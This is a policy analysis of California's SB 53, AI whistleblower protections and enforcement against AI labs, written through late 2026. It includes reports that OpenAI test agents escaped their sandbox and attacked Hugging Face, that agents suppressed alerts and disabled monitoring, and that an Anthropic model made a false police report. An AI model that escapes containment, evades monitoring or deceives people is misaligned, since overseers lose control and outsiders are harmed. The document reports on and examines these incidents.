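| Remedy | Existing Labor Code remedies | Lawsuits, court orders, legal fees | Left to legislators | Lawsuits, court orders; fines of up to $10,000 |

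Some changes between March and September weakened the bill, but others strengthened it. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from more than 100 people to more than 50. The signed law also created new duties for AI companies, and employees can report a company for breaking any of them.

### What can employees report before anyone is hurt?

The San Francisco Public Press argued that SB 53 appears to protect whistleblowers more broadly than it does. In a chart comparing the law with other whistleblower laws, it wrote that employees are "not protected" before harm occurs. Its main evidence was the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which must involve a death or an injury.

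The list helps define who counts as a covered employee, but the chart wrongly presents it as a description of what employees may report. Covered employees may report any specific, substantial danger to public health or safety that a catastrophic risk creates. The law defines a catastrophic risk, which exists before the harm occurs, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

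If a safety researcher finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus, and that managers plan to release it next month anyway, the researcher can go straight to the attorney general. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, though Rosenberg complained that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a flaw would cause.

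Rosenberg still had a point about uncertainty. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), warns that the high threshold may discourage people from coming forward. An employee who expects 49 deaths seems to have no protection, and one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may have none either. The law also limits the types of danger it covers. It includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, but not one that a person directs, however destructive.

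Employees can also report that their company has broken the law, and this part of SB 53 is much broader. LawAI points out that any employee has this right under the Labor Code, whether or not the job involves safety. SB 53 requires the largest AI companies to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk. An engineer who learns that the company skipped tests promised in its framework can therefore report the breach at once, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The working group had used almost the same example to show what whistleblower laws failed to cover, and SB 53 made such a lapse a violation, at least for the largest companies.

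Employees can report misleading public statements about catastrophic risk in the same way. According to LawAI, this is the first time they can safely tell the authorities that a company has misdescribed its safety work. They are not protected if they correct the company in public.

At a press event in November 2025, the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protected people who raised concerns before harm occurred. Wiener answered, a little hesitantly, that it would be "before or after". His answer matched the law's text for catastrophic risks and violations, but the law did not protect people who reported a smaller danger that broke no rule. Employees are probably more likely to encounter such a danger than a threat to more than 50 people.

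### Who is left out?

The definition of a covered employee is vague. LawAI thinks a court could read it to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Employees who are unsure whether they are covered would have to risk their jobs to find out. Reporting a violation would be safer for them, if they can identify one.

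Contractors cannot rely on either part of the law, unless a court decides that someone who works full-time for one company is really an employee. The omission is serious because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Public Press fairly compares the law with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors and let people report hazards far smaller than a catastrophe.

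Many AI companies were also outside the law at first. SB 53 applies only to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In late January 2026, LawAI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI. A frontier developer with annual revenue of more than $500 million counts as "large" and must follow a published framework and run an anonymous internal channel. Only OpenAI was known to have that much revenue, so it was the only company clearly bound by these requirements.

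### Fines, lawsuits and equity

California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections. For a company that takes in $500 million a year, that is 0.002% of revenue, and LawAI reasonably doubts that it would deter anyone. A large frontier developer that breaks SB 53's other rules could be fined as much as $1 million.

A lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat to the company. The signed law kept the rule that makes the company prove it had an independent reason for punishing a whistleblower, and it lets courts issue orders to stop retaliation. The law is less clear about how much money an employee could win. LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts further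 litigation over what relief is available. The uncertainty helps the company, which can afford to wait longer for an answer than an employee who has just lost a salary.

SB 53 doesn't mention equity clawbacks, as the San Francisco Public Press noticed. It does have a clause that mentions equity, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as an exception to the definition of catastrophic risk. Under this exception, a fall in share prices doesn't count towards the $1 billion in damage in that definition. The clause doesn't affect what an employee can recover, but the Public Press misread it to mean that whistleblowers could not recover losses if their disclosures lowered the company's share price.

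A court might well decide that cancelling someone's vested equity because of a protected report is illegal retaliation. Exclusion from a tender offer would be harder to challenge, since a company could point to its discretion over who may sell. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, departing employees would lose their equity unless they promised not to criticise the company in public. SB 53 offers no obvious defence against such terms, because nobody has made a protected report.

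### Would the law have helped Kokotajlo?

If SB 53 had been in force when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, it might not have applied to the company. Two months later, the Assembly's privacy committee estimated that training the most advanced models had taken about a tenth of the computing operations in SB 1047's threshold, which SB 53 also uses. OpenAI would have counted as a frontier developer only if it had already begun to train a much larger model.

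If California's law had been in force at the time, a court would probably have had to decide whether Kokotajlo was a covered employee, because he worked on governance, the question of how to manage powerful AI responsibly. He would also have needed to report something more specific than a general loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders, which is neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation. The Times story of 4 June included a better example, Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without the approval of OpenAI's safety board. If OpenAI's framework had required that approval, and if the company was responsible for the lapse, any employee could have reported it to the attorney general.

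SB 53 would not have protected Kokotajlo for criticising OpenAI in public and talking to reporters. He would still have had to choose between his vested equity and his freedom to criticise the company. SB 1047 would have given him a broader right to report risks, and whether he was a covered employee would not have been in question. But its whistleblower clause, like SB 53's, dealt with reports to officials, and it would not have settled the dispute over his equity.

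## Can a lab now be penalised for breaking a published safety promise?

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has allowed the state to fine a large AI company up to $1 million for breaking a safety promise in its own published framework. No such fine is publicly known. When the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, he relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. News stories about broken promises may have made SB 53's rules easier to pass, but the bill's own papers credit the companies' voluntary commitments and the governor's experts.

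### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. These include how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

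Each company decides what to promise on each subject, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025. A company that promises four weeks of testing has to test for four weeks, but it could defend almost any schedule if it promised only "appropriate" testing. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

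A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. This may allow a company to weaken a promise, release a model under the weaker version, and tell the public up to 30 days later. A court might instead hold the company to the version on its website when it released the model.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day of its release. Every developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model, which would have been a violation if SB 53 had been in force and had covered that model. Google could hardly have excused the delay by calling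 the release experimental, because SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to third parties for use.

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

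Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large ones also must not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a spokesperson said that the company had completed every promised test, relying on internal records that turned out to be wrong, the exception would probably protect the company from a false-statement claim. But the company would still have broken its duty to carry out the tests, because the exception applies only to statements.

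### What legislators took out

Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million in September 2025. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours and $10 million in about a week. The largest AI companies earn far more, so for them the fine matters mainly because of the publicity and legal trouble that come with it.

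The loss of independent audits probably matters more. Without them, the state has to learn about a broken promise from the company's own documents, its staff, or the press. A company must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but apparently it can say it used none.

The same amendments narrowed the list of critical safety incidents, mostly to events that hurt someone. Companies must report a model's deception even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The hacker who read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 would not have triggered any of these duties, so the company could lawfully keep a similar break-in secret today.

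Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company reported a particular event on time.

Business groups thought the remaining rules were still too harsh. In a letter reprinted in the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before the state could penalise them, and complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. That complaint is weak, because a company can amend its report later. The worry about paperwork is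 more reasonable, though the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation was.

The floor analysis also estimated that hiring staff to bring cases would cost the state's Department of Justice at least the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". That might pay for one or two lawyers, who would face some of the richest companies in the world.

### New York's version

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amended law also relies on published frameworks, and it drops the ban.

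| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

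New York gives companies less time to report and punishes repeat offenders more severely. It also has an office dedicated to this work, within an agency experienced in supervising banks and insurers. But the state's RAISE Act was not yet in force in early December 2026, so nobody could have broken it by then.

### A skipped test in 2024 and in 2026

Suppose a large lab promises that specialists will spend four weeks before each release checking whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A rival then announces a launch, and the lab's managers release their model without the check.

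In 2024, an employee who objected to a lab breaking a safety promise could have told a reporter, at the risk of losing their job. The story might have embarrassed the lab and led a few senators to write to it. The lab could have replied that it took safety seriously and would allow more time for testing in future, much as OpenAI did after the Post's story about GPT-4o. California's attorney general could in theory have sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans fraudulent business practices. But the state would have had to show that the promise was likely to mislead people, and no attorney general is known to have sued over a skipped safety test.

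In 2026, skipping the check is itself a violation. The lab must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model. That report may be incomplete if it doesn't mention that the check was skipped. If the lab says in it that specialists carried out the check, it has probably made a false statement. The attorney general could sue over each violation, and a court that found three separate violations could fine the lab up to $3 million. Any employee who knew about the skipped check could report it to the attorney general with legal protection.

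The lab might still take the risk. If releasing the model a month early brings in $50 million, a $3 million fine will not deter managers who care only about money. They could also rewrite the promise before the next launch. And the state has to find out that the lab skipped the check, which the lab has no reason to announce. A news story can tell officials where to look, which is more useful now than in 2024 because they have a specific penalty to threaten.

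### Where the rules came from

The idea of a compulsory safety plan is older than the OpenAI stories. SB 1047 already contained one in April 2024.

Supporters presented SB 53 as a way to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. After the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic told legislators in a letter of support that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many of its rivals already followed. The company also argued that without a law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to keep up with one another.

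The governor's working group gave Wiener political cover and much of the bill's design. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and the group had endorsed an approach it called "trust, but verify". Wiener followed only some of the group's advice. The group had cautioned against rules based on company size because a small developer, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build a powerful model. SB 53 nevertheless places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the business groups pointed out. The bill also lost its audits, which would have provided much of the verification.

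Wiener's office, Anthropic and the legislature's staff did not mention stories about broken promises when they gave their reasons for these rules. But Anthropic's fear that companies would cut back on safety to compete was easier to believe after April 2025, when the Financial Times reported shorter tests at OpenAI and Fortune reported the missing Gemini document. Both stories appeared a few months before Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53. They may have helped persuade legislators that voluntary promises were not enough, though the timing is the only evidence for this. The case that reporting influenced the whistleblower clauses is stronger.

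The law is mild because it was meant to codify existing practice. Anthropic could support SB 53 partly because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models. For a company in that position, the law adds little new work but makes it riskier to stop publishing them.

### Complaints that OpenAI broke SB 53

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require.

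This dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a promise that a company wrote for itself. OpenAI said its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had always meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A court would have to decide whether to go by what the company says it meant or by what an ordinary reader would have understood. If courts accepted the company's account, companies could use their own careless drafting as a defence. Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's AI safety laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

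The Midas Project made a second allegation in September. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its models, including assessments of the danger that people might lose control of them, but the group said the company had not done so for its new Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This case looks simpler than the first because outsiders can see whether a document is on a website. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. However, companies send summaries of assessments that cover only internal use to the state confidentially, and OpenAI might argue that some of its assessments were of this kind.

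By late 2026, no official was publicly known to have found a breach of SB 53 or sought a fine under it. Investigations are often secret, so this does not mean Bonta's office had dismissed the complaints.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks when some of the agents running on them escaped their sandbox, a testing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to Headwaters Wire's summary of California's complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging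 Face hack*, that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No deaths or injuries are known. The event was therefore probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Wiener's press release had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report within 15 days, but the law's final text may not have required OpenAI to report that hundreds of agents had escaped and attacked another company.

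### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the non-profit and the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

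In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Headwaters Wire reports that one of these policies was the Preparedness Framework, which calls for continuous, robust monitoring that OpenAI allegedly never put in place.

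Investigators had also learned that Hugging Face was one of many cases. OpenAI told them it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. This gap is the complaint's most concrete evidence that OpenAI was not being open. It would matter less if the 50 or so undisclosed incidents were trivial, but outsiders can't judge that without details. The state says OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

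Bonta argues on the state's behalf that OpenAI's unsafe testing and misleading assurances violate the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also argues that OpenAI's experiments are a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares, because they endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

The nuisance claim could let a judge order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, even if nobody was misled. But the state will probably have to show that the danger continues. In August, OpenAI announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring, so it can argue that it has dealt with the problem. The state's best answer may be OpenAI's statement in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

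The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, repayment of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if it counted each of 80 losses of control, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 hostile actions. The court could also count misleading statements.

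OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic's models were also involved in unauthorised actions in 2026, which supports his point about other labs but does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own monitoring. The court had not ruled on any of the claims by early December.

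### Why doesn't the case rest on SB 53?

On the front of its complaint, the state cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not mention SB 53 there or in the introduction to its case. The state could still bring SB 53 in, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. But in the case as announced, the state does not seek SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

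This is surprising, because SB 53 was designed to punish companies that ignore the monitoring rules in their own frameworks. One likely reason is that Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53 mainly offers fines. Another may be that SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could also have argued in its defence that the escaped agents posed no danger on that scale. Wiener's office had also stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, so the state needed other laws to address the damage to outsiders.

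Both laws that Bonta used existed in 2024, so a broken safety promise could have led to a lawsuit even then, if the state had had similar evidence and an equally serious incident.

### Did press reports lead to the lawsuit?

Press reports played a small part in starting the case. Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI, which announced it on 21 July. Bonta had opened an investigation by early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. The office had a particular interest in OpenAI because Bonta had approved the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included safety and security commitments.

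OpenAI also supplied much of the evidence. It published a report on the attack on 26 August, and Bonta used its later statements about disabled monitoring and the difficulty of supervising more capable models. This could discourage AI companies from being candid, since what they publish may later appear in a complaint. But OpenAI's silence also hurt it, because disclosing 27 incidents looked bad mainly in comparison with the 80 it had counted.

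OpenAI gave the attorney general's office that larger number during the investigation. The state had served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. The complaint says OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas otherwise consisted of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, the state learned more from its subpoenas than members of Congress had learned from their letters, and it can ask a court to enforce a subpoena.

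Reporters widened the story in September and October by describing attacks on other targets, which probably increased the pressure on Bonta to act. Elsewhere, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The California complaint mentions press coverage in its opening pages mostly to criticise it. It says that public reporting and OpenAI's own statements had evoked "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and obscured a predictable failure of management.

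News stories had a more direct role in a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in the same court four days before Bonta's. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites The New York Times on an attempted attack on a university's digital library, the BBC on a break-in at an Australian government health database, and ABC News on an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Bonta, the groups had no power to issue subpoenas before suing, and only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's transparency rules.

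## Can lab employees speak more freely than in 2024?

People who have left an AI company can criticise it more freely than in early 2024. Current employees have more legal protection if they report a danger to the authorities, but very little more if they talk to outside researchers or reporters. The main test came in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of sensitive information. The three deny giving outsiders anything confidential, and say their dismissal has made colleagues afraid to speak.

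### Two accounts of the October dismissals

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

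OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, after they protested publicly, it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say publicly what the information was or who had received it. An employer may have good reasons to be vague, since describing a leaked secret would spread it further, but outsiders can't check such a general accusation.

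In a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October, the researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its new Astra model. The site had published a story on the subject on 1 September.

The three gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he never got this reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never did. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety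 ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling *sensitive* information, and they deny sharing *confidential* information. Both claims may be true, since an employee could break a rule about which app to use without revealing any secret. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so the dispute may be over what counted as sensitive and who was entitled to decide.

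### The reported phone checks

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). OpenAI's public statements of 1 and 9 October did not include these details.

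If the reports are right, the messages, which are the best evidence for either side, may be gone. People use disappearing messages to hide wrongdoing, but also for ordinary privacy. OpenAI had already cited Redwood's assessment of the Hugging Face incident, along with METR's, in its August reply to Congress. It is not publicly known whether the chats with Greenblatt were related to that work.

OpenAI also had security concerns unrelated to these three. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. After such an arrest, a company might well enforce its information rules more strictly against everyone.

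### Did the dismissals frighten other staff?

The researchers wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They feared that OpenAI would use the affair to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

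The evidence for a chilling effect comes mostly from three people who had just lost their jobs. But dismissals can frighten staff even if OpenAI was right about the rules. An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong may avoid conversations that the company would have allowed. OpenAI could reduce that fear by telling staff exactly which acts it punished. It did send them a memo, which may have been more specific than its public statements.

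Critics reacted before they had the details. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) reported their alarm on 1 October, a week before the researchers published their letter.

### Would SB 53 have protected them?

California's SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers such as OpenAI. The three would also need employment contracts governed by California law, and public accounts do not establish this.

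Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, who may report dangers even when no law has been broken. LawAI thinks the definition is broad enough to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety. Balesni worked on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and one kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The definition depends on an employee's responsibilities, so it doesn't matter here whether the Hugging Face attack counted as such an incident. Wang's position is less clear, because a program manager might organise safety work without assessing any risks.

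Protection under SB 53 also depends on what an employee discloses. The law would not protect a routine technical conversation with METR, however useful for safety, because it would reveal neither a violation of the law nor a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 would not have protected even a serious warning from a covered employee if it went to someone outside the law's list of permitted recipients. Neither METR nor Greenblatt qualifies as one. METR was working at OpenAI's invitation, but that did not make it a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

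| Who receives the report | A violation of the law | A catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Protects any employee | Protects covered employees |
| Another government agency | Protects any employee | No protection |
| A manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Protects any employee | Protects covered employees, if the colleague is also covered |
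| An outside evaluator or researcher | No protection | No protection |
| A reporter | No protection | No protection |

Suppose a researcher had evidence that OpenAI had falsely told the public that it closely monitored its agents. If the statement was misleading about a catastrophic risk, it would violate SB 53, and the company could not lawfully fire the researcher for sending the evidence to the attorney general. SB 53 would not protect the researcher for sending the same evidence to Greenblatt.

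Employees who are unsure whether they have found a real danger may want to ask an outside expert, but SB 53 doesn't protect that conversation. The attorney general's office may not be able to answer the technical question, and LawAI warns that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous act is legal. The law also doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation if they report a client or help a government investigation.

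The three would have a better claim if they had warned managers about a violation or a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning probably contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, perhaps by showing what it found on their phones. It is not publicly known whether they gave such a warning.

### Why the 2024 release did not help them

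In 2024, OpenAI released former staff from exit agreements that limited what they could say after they left. Current staff are constrained mostly by confidentiality agreements, which apply from their first day, and by the company's power to dismiss them at will. Korbak risked his job if he told METR something his managers considered off limits. After he was dismissed, he could publicly call the decision unjust, but confidentiality still prevented him from publishing OpenAI's secrets to prove it.

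The earlier change lasted in one respect. The three criticised OpenAI by name about a week after they left, and the company responded publicly but is not known to have threatened their equity.

Their dismissals otherwise look much like two from the spring of 2024. OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had received an official warning for sending the board his memo about security, and that the company had questioned him about his loyalty before dismissing him, as the blogger Zvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. In both years OpenAI blamed the handling of information, at least one of the people it dismissed blamed a conflict over safety or security, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

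### The safety executive dismissed in January

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that she had objected to the launch and raised concerns about child safety only weeks before her dismissal. They see the dismissal as part of a pattern of silencing insiders, but acknowledge that almost no one can prove it was retaliation. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. The timing is suspicious, but an employee who objects to a product can also commit misconduct, and no public evidence shows which explanation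 is right.

SB 53 had just come into force, but it probably wouldn't have helped her much, because erotica on a chatbot isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If she had told her managers that the launch would break some other law, California's general whistleblower law might have protected her. But it doesn't protect an executive who merely thinks a legal product is a bad idea, even if she is worried about children.

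### What did Congress ask in 2026?

After the Hugging Face break-in, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to ask for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). They wanted to know how the models had got around OpenAI's safeguards and why the company had not noticed sooner.

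Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that Greg Casar's letter of 10 August contained 23 questions, with answers due by 24 August. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late.

Casar complained that OpenAI had not released the logs of what its agents did, and that the outside investigations it had cited were no substitute. The investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests had continued both times.

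Anthropic, like OpenAI, disappointed Rep. Greg Casar. It had failed to answer most of his questions about its own security lapses, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissed researchers. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", a description OpenAI disputes. They asked the company to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked it to maintain its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. The letter contained eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. According to Constantin, the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed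 anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered.

### The employees who warned about monitoring

In their letter of 29 October, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers cited The New York Times for this, so their letter is not independent confirmation. They complained that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had left out the warnings.

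On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This lends some support to the two employees, because it suggests that better monitoring could have caught the agents in time. The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because the company knew what kind of attack to look for when it ran it.

These two employees followed the usual company reporting policy and raised the problem with people who could fix it. If OpenAI's published framework had promised the missing monitoring, SB 53 would have protected them from punishment for reporting that it was missing. But the law does not require executives to act on a warning. On the Times's account, the main problem was that managers put the schedule first, which freedom to speak internally would not have solved.

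### How the letters compare with those of 2024

In 2024, Senator Brian Schatz's group asked OpenAI in a letter about employees' cybersecurity concerns, and the company skipped the question. In 2026, lawmakers learned about the staff's monitoring warnings from a newspaper rather than from OpenAI's reply to their letter.

OpenAI took nine days to answer Schatz and three weeks to answer Casar, and the replies also differed in content. In 2024 it could repeat its promise about non-disparagement agreements, which was a small concession. A promise never to dismiss people for sharing safety information would be a much larger one. OpenAI would have to decide in advance what counts as safety information, and a description of how a model works could easily be both a safety concern and a trade secret. The lawmakers had a good reason to ask for the promise, but OpenAI could reasonably object to one without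 limits.

Casar's group, like Schatz's, could not compel an answer. House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath but were in the minority, and Stanciuc reported that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

### Has scrutiny made the companies more secretive?

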